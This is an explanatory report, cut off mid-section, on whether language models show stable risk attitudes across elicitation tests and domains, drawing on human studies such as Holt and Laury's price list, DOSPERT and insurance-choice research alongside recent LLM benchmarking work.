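# Do language models have stable risk attitudes across tests and domains?

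## What risk attitudes are and how they are measured

A risk attitude is how much average payoff a chooser will give up to avoid a gamble or to take one. A risk-averse chooser prefers a sure sum to a gamble with a higher average payoff. A risk-neutral chooser looks only at the average, and a risk-seeking one accepts a lower average in order to gamble. Economists and psychologists have developed many tests to measure people's risk attitudes, including lists of gambles, investment questions, games and questionnaires. Researchers now give the same tests to large language models and report a risk attitude for each model.

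If a model turns down a coin flip for money and takes a smaller sure amount, that choice may not predict which insurance policy it would choose for a customer. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) argue that a test in a safe setting is useful if it predicts what a model will do in a new one. They acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed, and that a model's answers to lottery questions may not predict its behaviour when it acts as an agent and safety is at stake.

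### From a choice to a number

Mikaelson and colleagues offered language models a gamble with a 50% chance of winning 20 play-money tokens and a 50% chance of winning nothing. The gamble's expected value, its average payoff with each outcome weighted by its probability, is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a chooser finds as good as the gamble. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent. If the certainty equivalent is 9 tokens, the risk premium is 1 token, which is the average payoff the chooser gives up to avoid the uncertainty. Researchers often express the risk premium as a percentage of the expected value, here 10%.

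The calculation of risk premiums varies between papers, which can mislead readers who compare them. When Mikaelson and colleagues report premiums as percentages, they reverse the subtraction, so a risk-averse model gets a negative number. To compare gambles of different shapes, they divide by the spread of the payoffs instead of the expected value, which gives a different figure for the same choice. From here on, a positive premium means risk aversion.

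A risk premium belongs to one gamble. To get from there to a different gamble, researchers need a theory of how the chooser values amounts, and a common one is constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA. Under CRRA the utility of an amount x, meaning its worth to the chooser, is

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r),

with the natural logarithm of x taking its place when r = 1. The chooser picks the option with the highest expected utility. When r is zero, utility simply tracks the amount and the chooser is risk neutral. When r is above zero, each further dollar adds less utility than the one before, so an even bet to win or lose the same sum is a bad deal. When r is below zero the reverse holds and the chooser seeks risk. Here too notation varies: Crosetto and Filippin (2013), in *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Five Risk Elicitation Methods*, write utility as x^r, which puts risk neutrality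 at 1 and makes lower values more cautious.

Constant relative risk aversion is a strong assumption because it implies that multiplying every payoff by the same factor doesn't change a chooser's preferences. A chooser who is indifferent between 9 tokens and a coin flip for 20 must also be indifferent between 9,000 and a coin flip for 20,000. Holt and Laury (2002) tested this on people in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* and found that it fails. With payoffs of a few dollars, about two thirds of their subjects were risk-averse. When they multiplied the payoffs by 20 and paid them in cash, the share rose to about 81%. Increasing hypothetical payoffs made little difference.

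It is also unclear what r measures. Someone who prefers a small sure sum to a slim chance of a fortune may dislike uncertainty, or may just have no use for a fortune. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that economic models often combine these two motives in a single parameter, and that their own tests do not separate them.

### The tests

An elicitation task is any test from which a researcher infers a risk attitude. The best known is Holt and Laury's price list, a menu of ten choices between a safer lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. In both lotteries, the probability of the higher prize is 1 in 10 in the first row and rises by a tenth per row, so the last row is a choice between a certain $2.00 and a certain $3.85. The safer lottery has the higher expected value in the first four rows, by $1.17 in the first and $0.16 in the fourth, and the riskier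 lottery has the higher expected value in the rest. A risk-neutral person therefore chooses the safer lottery four times and then switches.

The number of safe choices gives a range for r. Four safe choices fit any r between −0.15 and 0.15, which Holt and Laury label risk neutral. Five fit the range from 0.15 to 0.41, and six the range from 0.41 to 0.68. Nine or more put r above 1.37, which they label "stay in bed". Because each count covers a range, two choosers with somewhat different attitudes can make the same number of safe choices.

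A certainty-equivalent list keeps the gamble fixed and varies the sure amount offered as the alternative. In *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, Holzmeister and Stefan (2020) had 198 students choose between a lottery that paid €15 or €5 and each of nine sure amounts from €5 to €15. A student's certainty equivalent lies between the last sure amount they reject and the first they accept. Mikaelson and colleagues use the same method with eleven sure amounts, from 5 to 15 tokens.

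Gneezy and Potters (1997), in *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods*, introduced an investment question to study whether people take less risk when they look at their returns more often. In the version Charness and Gneezy (2010) used in *Portfolio Choice and Risk Attitudes*, you have $10 and may invest any part of it. Half the time you lose what you invested, and half the time you get back 2.5 times as much. Each invested dollar returns $1.25 on average, so a risk-neutral person invests everything. Their 275 participants, across ten variants of the experiment, invested about 70% on average. Crosetto and Filippin observe that the question cannot be used to distinguish risk-neutral people from risk-seeking ones, since both would invest everything. They add that people may treat the $10 as a reference point, so a small investment could reflect a particular dislike of losses rather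 than a dislike of uncertainty.

Two of the tests are games in which the player decides when to stop. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, the player earns a little with every pump of a balloon but loses those earnings if it bursts, which happens at an unknown point. Crosetto and Filippin told players that the balloon could take at most 100 pumps. At 10 cents a pump, a risk-neutral player who thinks every bursting point is equally likely stops at 50. If the balloon bursts early, the researcher never learns where the player meant to stop. In the Columbia Card Task, the player turns over face-down cards for small gains and has to decide when to stop before a loss card turns up. Researchers measure risk-taking by the number of pumps in the first game and the number of cards turned over in the second.

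Risk attitudes can also be measured with questionnaires, in which people describe themselves. The most widely used in this literature is the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale, or DOSPERT. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, had respondents rate how likely they would be to do risky things in five domains: financial (with investing and gambling separate), health and safety, recreational, ethical, and social. Blais and Weber (2006), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, shortened it to the 30-item form that is now standard. Its items include sunbathing without sunscreen (health and safety), piloting a small plane (recreational), keeping a lost wallet with $200 in it (ethical), and starting a new career in your mid-thirties (social). The separate domains allow for a person who takes recreational risks but avoids financial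 ones. Blais and Weber also examined how closely people's stated risk-taking is related to how risky they think an activity is. Someone who sunbathes without sunscreen, for example, may not think it dangerous.

The questionnaire is a self-report, while the lists, the investment question and the games are behavioural tasks, in which the researcher infers risk-taking from choices. Charness, Gneezy and Imas (2013), in *Experimental methods*, advise choosing a method that suits the research question and the people being studied. This is sensible for a single experiment, but it means that published risk attitudes come from different tests, whose results agree only weakly in people.

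### Putting the tests to a language model

A model can answer the same question differently each time because the software picks each piece of its reply at random, using probabilities that the model computes. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is, and at a temperature of 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Researchers can therefore ask a question many times and count the answers. Mikaelson and colleagues give the model each of eleven choices 50 times at temperature 1, for a total of 550 answers per wording of the question. They then find the certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which the model is as likely to take the gamble as not. If a model nearly always takes the gamble over a sure 8 tokens, splits evenly at 9 and nearly always takes the sure amount at 10, its certainty equivalent is 9.

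The sure amounts rise in steps of one token, so the test can't locate a switching point exactly. If a model gambles against 9 sure tokens but takes 10, its fitted switching point is about 9.5. A risk-neutral model would make the same choices if it broke the tie at 10 in favour of the sure amount, so Mikaelson and colleagues treat a value near 9.5 as risk neutral. When the models played for themselves, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both came out at 9.50, with an interval from 9.02 to 9.98, which is just the gap between two steps. The plain formula would give these models a premium of 5%, which could be mistaken for slight caution.

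A switching point exists only if the choices are consistent. A person or model that takes 8 sure tokens over the gamble but refuses 11 has no usable certainty equivalent. Mikaelson and colleagues found this kind of inconsistency in some conditions for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, and left those values out. In Holt and Laury's study, 28 of the 212 human subjects also went back to the safe option at least once after switching away from it on their first list.

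Asking one model the same question fifty times shows how consistently it responds to that prompt, whereas Holt and Laury's 212 subjects can show how risk attitudes vary in a population. More repetition narrows the uncertainty about that model and prompt but gives no information about other models or wordings. Mikaelson and colleagues tested nine models in this part of their study.

The other approach is to read the model's probabilities directly instead of sampling its answers. Before a model writes anything, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a unit of text). If the prompt ends where the model has to answer "A" or "B", a researcher with access to the model's internals can read the probabilities of those two answers. A model that puts 0.7 on the sure amount and 0.3 on the gamble would take the sure amount about 700 times if asked a thousand times, so one reading can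 replace many samples. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) measured all their outcomes this way in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They gave the card task, the balloon task, DOSPERT and a general personality questionnaire to four models with open internals, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The method suits models that answer at once. If a model first writes out its reasoning, the probability of "A" depends on what it wrote, so the researcher has to go back to sampling.

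With either approach, the payoffs are usually imaginary. Mikaelson and colleagues run a version in which they tell the model that its token total will determine, for instance, how many extra processor cores it gets, but they do not try to convince it that anyone will deliver them. This limits at least the comparison with people, because Holt and Laury's subjects became much more cautious at high stakes only when the money was real.

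### One value of r in three choices

If a model has a single risk attitude, one number from one test should determine its answers in the others. For example, a model that is indifferent between 9 sure tokens and a 50% chance of 20 has a certainty equivalent of 9 for that gamble. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, came close to this in the study by Mikaelson and colleagues, with a certainty equivalent of 9.10 when it played for itself.

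Indifference means that the two options have the same expected utility. The division by 1 − r appears on both sides and cancels, and the zero outcome contributes nothing, so

9^(1−r) = 0.5 × 20^(1−r).

Rearranging gives (20/9)^(1−r) = 2. Taking logarithms gives 1 − r = ln 2 / ln(20/9) = 0.693 / 0.799 = 0.868, so r is about 0.13.

Now give the same model the investment question with $10. If it invests k dollars, it ends with 10 − k when the investment fails and 10 + 1.5k when it succeeds, each with probability one half. The best k is the one at which a further dollar adds as much expected utility through the good outcome as it takes away through the bad one:

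1.5 × (10 + 1.5k)^(−r) = (10 − k)^(−r).

This rearranges to (10 + 1.5k) / (10 − k) = 1.5^(1/r). With the unrounded r of 0.132, the right-hand side is about 21.6, so the model should invest about $8.90 of its $10. A person who invested $7, the average share in Charness and Gneezy's experiment, would have an r of about 0.21.

The insurance choice also depends on the buyer's wealth. A buyer with $10,000 and a 10% chance of losing $1,000 has an expected loss of $100. Without insurance, expected utility is proportional to 0.9 × 10,000^0.868 + 0.1 × 9,000^0.868, and a certain wealth of about $9,899.4 gives the same utility. The model should therefore pay at most $10,000 minus that amount, or about $100.6, for full cover. With an r of 0.13, that is about 60 cents more than the expected loss.

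The same formulas give predictions for other values of r. The last column counts the safe choices in Holt and Laury's list.

| r | Sure tokens as good as a 50% chance of 20 | Amount invested out of $10 | Highest price for full insurance | Safe choices out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $10.00 | $100.0 | 4 |
| 0.13 | 9 | $8.90 | $100.6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | $3.30 | $102.4 | 6 |
| 2 | any amount above 0 | $0.80 | $109.9 | 9 |

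The tests differ greatly in how sensitive they are to the same risk attitude. On Holt and Laury's list, our model is indistinguishable from a risk-neutral one, and their insurance prices differ by well under a dollar. The investment question is much more sensitive. A model that switches between 8 and 9 tokens has a fitted certainty equivalent of 8.5 and should invest about $7.50, while one that switches between 9 and 10 should invest about $9.90. A single step in the gamble test therefore changes the predicted investment by almost a quarter of the money, but changes the insurance price only from $100.9 to $100.3. So a failed prediction for the investment question may only reflect coarse measurement of the gamble, and a successful prediction for insurance may mean very little if a risk-neutral model would have done the same.

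In the bottom row, a chooser with $10,000 needs an r of about 2 to buy a policy priced only 10% above the expected loss. Under CRRA, anyone with an r of 1 or more finds ending with nothing so bad that they would take a hundredth of a token over the coin flip for 20. A model that gives up the flip only for 9 tokens or more and also buys that policy does not have a single r across the two choices. It might have a different attitude to losses or to insurance, or the assumed $10,000 might be the wrong figure, and a model has no wealth of its own to use instead. The rest of this report tests predictions of this kind, from one test to another and from gambles to decisions about insurance, investment, health and safety.

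## How far human risk attitudes agree across tests and domains

Psychologists have long doubted that one test of risk-taking could replace another. Holzmeister and Stefan trace the doubt to 1964, when the psychologist Paul Slovic suggested that risk-taking might not be a single thing. The studies they review report about 90 correlations between pairs of tests, ranging from −0.33 to 0.86. A correlation of 1 means, roughly, that people rank in the same order on both tests, while 0 means that their rank on one test doesn't help predict their rank on the other. A negative correlation means that people who are more cautious on one test tend to be bolder on the other.

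Standard decision theory predicts little variation across risk tests because it assumes procedural invariance, meaning that people should show the same preferences whichever of several equivalent methods researchers use to elicit them. This assumption repeatedly fails in risk tests, a pattern researchers call the risk elicitation puzzle.

### Six tests for the same 1,507 people

In Basel and Berlin, 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 each spent a day taking tests of risk-taking. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, describe the full battery of 39 measures, which includes questionnaires as well as behavioural tasks. The Basel–Berlin researchers also compared six of the behavioural tasks in more detail. Three of these appeared in the previous section: the balloon task, the card task and Holt and Laury's list.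 The other three were

- a set of 56 lottery choices arranged in price lists,
- an adaptive task, in which the computer adjusted pairs of lotteries to find the point where the participant was indifferent, and
- a marbles task, in which participants looked at a grid of black and white marbles and judged whether it offered a better gamble than even odds.

Participants started with a bonus of 15 Swiss francs or 10 euros, which they could double or lose depending on their choices in one randomly drawn task. None of the six tasks mentioned investments, health or any other real-life setting, so the results can't simply reflect different attitudes to different domains.

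The researchers first tested whether people showed the same attitude in every task, labelling each person risk averse or risk seeking by comparison with someone who always maximises expected value. The balloon task classed nobody as risk seeking, the card task classed 79% that way, and the other four classed between 16% and 32% that way. Only 13% of participants received the same label in all six tasks. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because most of the tasks label most people risk averse. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random within each task, about 9% of the resulting sets still had the same label in all six. Similarly, 53% of real participants had the same label in at least five tasks, against about 50% after shuffling.

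The tests agreed only weakly on how people ranked from most cautious to boldest. The fifteen correlations between people's ranks were all positive but small. Differences in how bold each test makes everyone look can't explain this, because they wouldn't change the order of the ranks. The highest correlation was 0.34, between Holt and Laury's list and the other set of price lists, which are similar in format. The lowest was 0.06, and eight were 0.14 or less. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.14 means that someone in the bolder half on one test has about a 54% chance of being in the bolder half on the other. At 0.34 the chance is about 61%.

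The problem might also lie in describing people by a single number. Cumulative prospect theory, the best-known alternative to expected utility, uses three numbers, which measure how strongly a person responds to a larger prize, how much they distort probabilities, and how much more a loss weighs for them than a gain of the same size (loss aversion). Someone could look cautious in a task with possible losses and bold in one without, even if all three stayed fixed. But when the researchers estimated these numbers for each person in the three tasks that suited the theory, the correlations between estimates from different tasks were no higher than 0.12.

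The typical values also differed widely between tasks. In the two lottery tasks, the median participant weighted losses 1.36 and 1.64 times as heavily as equal gains. In the card task the ratio was 0.43, so the same people seemed to care less about losses than about gains. The median exponent that measures sensitivity to prizes was 0.86 in one of the lottery tasks and 0.10 in the card task. A prize ten times as large feels about seven times as good at an exponent of 0.86, but only about 1.3 times as good at 0.10. People's appetite for money is unlikely to change that much within a day.

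A likelier explanation is that people approached the tasks differently. For each participant and task, the researchers tested whether prospect theory, expected utility or random choice best described the decisions, penalizing more complicated models. Prospect theory fit best for 81% of people in the price lists but only 36% in the adaptive lotteries, where expected utility fit best for 51%. In the card task, random choice fit best for 36%. Only 17% of participants had the same best model in all three tasks. That model was always prospect theory, and these people were no more consistent in their risk-taking than the rest.

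### Whether people notice the difference

Holzmeister and Stefan gave their 198 students in Innsbruck three more tasks besides the certainty-equivalent list described earlier. One was Holt and Laury's list with payoffs multiplied by five. In the second, the bomb task, students chose how many of 100 boxes to collect and earned €0.50 for each, but lost those earnings if they collected the one box that contained a bomb. In the third, students picked one of six options, ranging from a certain €9 to a coin flip between €24 and nothing. Each student did the tasks in random order and was paid for one of them.

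The authors translated every choice into a range for the CRRA coefficient r and checked, for each pair of tasks, whether a student's two ranges overlapped. A student with one fixed r who made no mistakes would score 6 out of 6. The average was 2.8. Some overlap happens by luck, so Holzmeister and Stefan simulated three kinds of artificial student, 10,000 of each:

- students who chose uniformly at random, who averaged 1.3 overlaps;
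- students who drew each answer independently from the answers real students had given in that task, so that their choice in one task had no connection with their choice in another;
- students who each had a single underlying r, with random variation added afresh in every task.

The real students' results looked most like those of the artificial students who treated each task independently. The artificial students with one noisy r were clearly more consistent than the real ones. This comparison depends on how much noise the simulation included. The noise and the differences between people both had a standard deviation of 0.3. With more noise, the students with one noisy r would have looked more like those who treated each task independently, so the simulation rules out a moderately noisy risk attitude but not a very noisy one.

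At the group level, estimates of r were 0.39 for the choice among six options, 0.60 for Holt and Laury's list, 0.63 for the bomb task and 0.84 for the certainty-equivalent list. The effect of these differences depends on the gamble. For the coin flip between €15 and €5 that the students faced, the certainty equivalent is about €9.48 at the lowest estimate and €8.87 at the highest, a difference of less than one step on the certainty-equivalent list. For a coin flip between €20 and nothing, it is about €6.46 at the lowest and €0.28 at the highest. An estimate from a list of mild gambles can therefore give a badly wrong forecast for a severe one.

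After each decision, the students rated how risky their choice was on a scale from 1 to 7. In tasks where the group took more risk, it also rated its choices as riskier, and each extra point of perceived risk went with an r about 0.13 lower. The students also rated the tasks where their choices were noisier as more complex. Holzmeister and Stefan conclude that the students knowingly took different amounts of risk in different tasks, and that this behaviour should not be called "inconsistent".

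This conclusion goes slightly beyond the ratings. The ratings show that students understood how risky each choice was, which counts against the idea that they misread the tasks. But a student could pick the flip between €24 and nothing on a whim and still see that it is riskier than a certain €9, so the ratings don't show that students compared their choices across tasks and stood by the differences.

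### Questionnaires and a general factor

Besides the behavioural tasks discussed so far, the full Basel–Berlin battery included 22 questionnaire scores, among them the DOSPERT domains, and eight frequency measures, which are reports of how often people smoke, drink, gamble or take similar risks. After allowing for age, sex and study centre, Frey and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.20 between questionnaire scores, 0.18 between frequency measures and only 0.08 between behavioural measures. Across types of measure, the average correlation was 0.13 between questionnaires and frequency measures, 0.06 between questionnaires and behavioural measures, and 0.03 between behavioural and frequency measures. How much people reported drinking or gambling was thus more closely related to their questionnaire answers than to their choices in paid games.

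Frey and colleagues then used a bifactor model, which splits each score into a part shared with all the measures, a part shared with a few related ones, and a remainder. They found a general factor of risk preference, R, which came from the questionnaires and extended to the frequency measures. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used to Capture Individual Differences*, a later study with the same data, reports that R captured 61% of the variance that the factors explained together, so it accounted for less than 61% of all the differences between people. Seven narrower factors covered health, finance, recreation, impulsivity, traffic, work and choices among monetary lotteries. Among the 109 people retested after six months, R had a test–retest reliability of 0.85, while many of the behavioural measures were much less reliable.

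There is good evidence that people have a general risk attitude, but it comes mostly from self-reports. Lottery tasks, which economists designed to measure risk attitudes, load on a separate factor.

The largest synthesis of this evidence, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found similar results using individual data from surveys that followed the same people over time. Its analysis of agreement between tests covers 356 measures, 460,333 respondents and 65,432 correlations, with an average correlation of 0.17. Questionnaires about risk-taking correlated with one another at 0.41 on average, measures of how often people take risks at 0.21, and behavioural tasks at 0.20. Measures from different categories correlated at about 0.1 or less on average.

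Two measures agreed better when they concerned the same domain or belonged to the same category. Matching domains accounted for 11.2% of the variation in the correlations, and matching categories for 7.5%. The behavioural tasks in these surveys nearly all concern money, through investment, gambling or insurance, while the questionnaires also cover areas such as health, driving and ethics. The behavioural tasks still agreed with one another less well than the questionnaires did, although one would expect measures with a narrower range to agree better.

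Bagaïni and colleagues point out that the data leave many questions open. They included only long-running surveys, which use few behavioural tasks, and they made many judgement calls when sorting measures into domains. They don't think researchers should abandon the idea of a general risk attitude yet, but they think researchers should stop treating the measures as interchangeable.

### From the laboratory to insurance and savings

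Insurance records show what people do with their own money. A household's choice of deductible, the part of each claim that it pays itself, reveals something about its attitude to risk. Suppose a household makes a claim in 5% of years and can lower its deductible from $500 to $250 for an extra $30 a year. The lower deductible saves it 5% of $250, or $12.50 a year on average, so a household that accepts the offer gives up $17.50 a year to reduce its uncertainty. If it has a single risk attitude, the r implied by its car insurance choice should also fit its home insurance choice.

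Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, used households' choices of car and home insurance deductibles to test whether risk preferences are stable. They rejected that hypothesis because many households were more risk averse about their homes than about their cars. The result held under several other modelling assumptions. But the main analysis assumes that households maximise expected utility and know how likely they are to make a claim. A family that overestimates the chance of a burst pipe will pay too much for a low deductible on its home, which looks like extra risk aversion.

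Economists have often assumed that risk attitudes are stable instead of testing whether they are. In *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016) assumed that a household has the same preferences in three lines of insurance, using a model that allows for several departures from expected utility. If preferences are stable, each choice carries information about the others, so the assumption let them narrow the range of parameters that could explain a household's choices. Because they assumed stability, their results are not evidence that people have stable risk attitudes.

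The evidence for agreement looks stronger for how people rank against one another than for how much risk each person accepts. In *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) tested whether people who accept more risk than their peers in one decision also do so in others. They used records of thousands of employees at Alcoa, an American aluminium company, who chose health, disability and other insurance through their employer and decided how to invest their 401(k), a workplace pension account. They rejected the hypothesis that risk preferences in different domains are unrelated, and found a substantial common component across the five kinds of insurance.

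This doesn't contradict the findings on car and home insurance. A whole population can be more cautious about homes than about cars while the same families are the most cautious in both. The agreement in ranks may be enough to predict which customers will buy extra cover, but it isn't enough to take r from one choice and compute the price a particular family will pay in another.

The size of the stakes matters too. *Different Contexts* (Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu, 2018) compared households' rankings by risk aversion across five insurance choices. Three were choices of deductible in property insurance, and two were choices of how much liability insurance would pay if the household had to compensate someone else. Rankings were stable between choices with similar stakes but not between choices with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this.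 The result is a problem for laboratory tests, in which people typically play for tens of euros, because researchers mostly want to use them to predict decisions about much larger sums.

Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, linked laboratory-style tests to real decisions. In May and June 2020 they surveyed 4,282 Dutch employees and self-employed people, and Statistics Netherlands matched the answers to official records of savings, investments, debts and occupation. Participants rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, both in general and in finances, career and health. They also completed three types of price list and a task in which they divided €75 between a certain payment and a later, often uncertain one. One participant in five received real money for these tasks, up to €186.

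The researchers looked at seven kinds of behaviour. Five came from the official records: the amount of savings, whether the household had investments, the share of its financial assets in investments, whether it had debts other than mortgages and student loans, and whether the person was self-employed. Participants themselves reported the other two, which were how well they kept their distance from others and how well they washed their hands during the pandemic. Each of the four self-ratings had a statistically significant relationship with at least six of the seven behaviours, while none of the incentivised tasks was related to more than three.

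The effects also differed in size. A one-standard-deviation increase in willingness to take financial risks was associated with an 11-percentage-point higher chance of having investments, which 30% of the sample had. The same increase in willingness to take career risks was associated with a 12-point higher chance of being self-employed, while the largest effect of any incentivised task on self-employment was about 2 points. The tasks predicted social distancing better, as all of them were related to it, though mostly weakly.

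The self-ratings were also most closely related to behavior in their own domain. The career question had the strongest relationship with self-employment, the financial question with investments, and the health question with distancing and handwashing. We would expect this if people have partly separate risk attitudes in different domains.

There are reasons to be cautious about the better results for questionnaires. People who run their own business may call themselves risk-takers for that reason. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that questionnaires are more reliable partly because people answer them by drawing on memories of many past episodes. A self-rating may then predict behaviour because it summarises past behaviour, and it would be less useful for a kind of decision the person has never faced. Three studies reviewed by Bokern and colleagues, all of which included self-ratings, also gave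 weaker results. No method was related to more than two of eight behaviours among 661 people in Britain, or to more than three of eleven in 760 rural Thai households. In a representative Dutch sample of 1,122 people, no method was related to any of the six behaviours that participants reported.

A taste for risk is hard to separate from the habit of taking it. DOSPERT mixes the two to some extent, since it asks how likely people are to do something. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* treats attraction to risk separately from the frequency of risky behaviour. Its participants used Swedish-language questionnaires to rate how attracted they were to risks in general and in six domains. The paper concludes that a general preference for risk is a poor guide to how often people take risks.

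### Noise, confusion, or preferences made on the spot

There are three main explanations for why the tests disagree. People may have a stable attitude that the tests measure badly, they may misunderstand the tests, or they may have no fixed attitude and work out a preference when asked. All three can be partly true, and different ones matter for different pairs of tests.

Noise is the easiest to check. If people answer the same question differently on two occasions, the errors will lower its correlation with any other test, whatever their real attitudes. Bokern and colleagues measured most attitudes twice and used each answer to correct for errors in the other, a method Gillen and colleagues introduced in 2019. The method assumes that the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, so whatever the two answers have in common reflects the person's attitude. The table compares Bokern and colleagues'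 results before and after correction with the averages from the other large studies.

| Pair of measures | Frey and colleagues, average | Bagaïni and colleagues, average | Bokern and colleagues, uncorrected | Bokern and colleagues, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two behavioural tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.88 |
| Two questionnaire measures | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.53 to 0.94 |
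| One of each | 0.06 | about 0.1 or less | 0.07 to 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.39 |

Correcting for measurement error raised correlations most between similar tests. The correlation between two types of price list, one with varying probabilities and one with a varying top prize, rose from 0.45 to 0.88. Correlations between the price lists and the task of dividing €75 rose only from 0.20–0.22 to 0.30–0.39. So noise explains most of the disagreement between two price lists, but much less of the disagreement between a price list and a different kind of task. The Basel–Berlin researchers deliberately chose very different kinds of tasks, which probably explains why they found that the correction made little difference.

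The figures from Bagaïni and colleagues lead to a similar conclusion. They put average reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, at 0.25 for behavioural tasks and 0.61 for self-ratings. Two tasks with a reliability of 0.25 can't be expected to correlate above 0.25 even if they measure the same thing, so the observed average of 0.20 is not far from the maximum. For a behavioural task and a self-rating, the maximum is about 0.39, and the observed average of 0.1 or less is well below it. Bagaïni and colleagues give noise a smaller role, because reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in correlations across pairs of measures. But that figure concerns whether pairs of more reliable measures agree better than other pairs, not what the average correlation would be without noise.

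Noise also can't explain the gap in predicting behaviour. When Bokern and colleagues corrected for it, relationships that were already significant became stronger, but the incentivised tasks generally didn't gain new significant ones. The correction also treats consistent response habits as risk attitudes. For example, someone may switch near the middle of a list both times because it feels like a reasonable place to switch. Some of the 0.88 correlation between two price lists may come from such habits.

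Confusion is an error that can push people's choices in a particular direction. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), a meta-analysis, compared two explanations of why people with lower cognitive ability seem to take different risks. They might have different attitudes to risk, or they might make more mistakes. Random choices look risk seeking in most tasks, so researchers could misread those mistakes as a taste for risk. The evidence favoured the second explanation.

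Random answers imply different risk attitudes on different tests. Someone who chooses at random in each of Holt and Laury's ten rows makes five safe choices on average and appears mildly risk averse. If the same person invests a random part of the $10 in the investment question, they invest $5 on average, which implies an r of about 0.32. But they appear risk neutral on a certainty-equivalent list centred on the gamble's expected value, and in a balloon task where every bursting point is equally likely. Confused participants will therefore appear to change their risk attitude from one test to the next, even if they have none. Crosetto and Filippin showed with simulations that the mechanics of the tasks can produce some of the differences in measured risk attitudes, although substantial differences remained after they allowed for this.

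Most direct tests suggest that confusion isn't the main cause of the inconsistency. Neither the Basel–Berlin researchers nor Holzmeister and Stefan found that people who were better with numbers were more consistent. The students' consistency was also unrelated to their scores on questions about the tasks. Among the Dutch participants, 89% answered every comprehension question about the €75 task correctly on the first attempt, and 93% did so for the price lists.

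Bokern and colleagues repeated their analysis with the 1,114 people who made no detectable mistakes and gave the instructions top marks for clarity. The results changed noticeably only for investing. In this group, a one-standard-deviation higher score on the price list with varying probabilities was associated with a 10-percentage-point higher chance of having investments, compared with 2 points in the full sample. The €75 task and the price list with a varying sure amount also became related to having investments, though the second was significant only at the 10% level used here, not the 5% level used in the main analysis. Confusion may well hide a connection between lotteries and investing, but it doesn't explain why lotteries are so poorly related to saving, debt and self-employment.

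The remaining explanation is that people construct their preferences when asked for them, and that the form of the question influences the result. The idea came out of research on preference reversals, in which people choose one of two lotteries and then put a higher price on the other. The usual account is that choosing draws attention to the probabilities, while pricing draws attention to the size of the prizes. The Basel–Berlin researchers favour constructed preferences as the explanation for their own data, and the strongest evidence for it is that people's strategies changed from task to task. Someone with a fixed risk attitude who sometimes made mistakes would make more of them in some tasks than in others, but would have no obvious reason to maximise expected utility in one task and follow prospect theory in the next. The Innsbruck students' ratings also fit this explanation, since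 students who had only made mistakes would not be expected to see their choices in one task as systematically riskier than in another.

The evidence that people construct their risk preferences during a test is less direct than it looks. Holzmeister and Stefan observe that researchers can test whether preferences are stable only by assuming that the methods measure the same preference, and can test the methods only by assuming that preferences are stable. When two tests disagree, either assumption could be wrong. Someone with one stable attitude to investing and another to games would produce the same disagreement if they saw the price list as an investment and the card task as a game. Holzmeister and Stefan checked for this by asking students whether each task felt like investing, gambling or insurance. Students did not choose more consistently across tasks that felt alike, but Holzmeister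 and Stefan describe their measure as crude.

There is also too much agreement for a strong version of the theory, in which people invent a preference from nothing each time and their answers to one question don't predict their answers to another at all. All fifteen correlations between the Basel–Berlin tasks were positive, as were all of those in the Dutch study. R hardly changed over six months, and Alcoa employees who took more risk than their colleagues with one kind of insurance had some tendency to do so with others. More plausibly, people bring a weak general inclination to each decision, and the format often outweighs it. Bagaïni and colleagues similarly suggest that laboratory tasks may be so tightly structured that they leave little room for differences between people to show.

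## What a stable risk attitude would require

"Stable" can mean at least five things when applied to a risk attitude. From roughly the easiest to meet to the hardest, they are:

- repeatability, where a chooser gives the same answer to the same question when asked again;
- invariance, where the answer stays the same when only irrelevant features change, such as the wording or the order of the options;
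- rank-order stability, where the same choosers are the more cautious ones in every task, even if everyone's level shifts;
- prediction, where a measurement from one task correctly forecasts choices in a new one;
- a common cause, where one underlying attitude produces the choices in all the tasks, so that changing it changes them all.

### Repetition and rewording

A repeatable answer is unlikely to be a fluke. Mikaelson and colleagues measure repeatability by the standard deviation of a model's certainty equivalent over repeated runs of one prompt. It was below 0.04 tokens for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.31 tokens for Claude Opus 5. (Their text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but a larger standard deviation means less stable answers.)

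A model can give repeatable answers for reasons unrelated to risk. One that always picks the first option will give the same answer each time a question is repeated, but it will look extremely risk seeking if the researcher lists the gamble first and extremely risk averse if the sure amount comes first.

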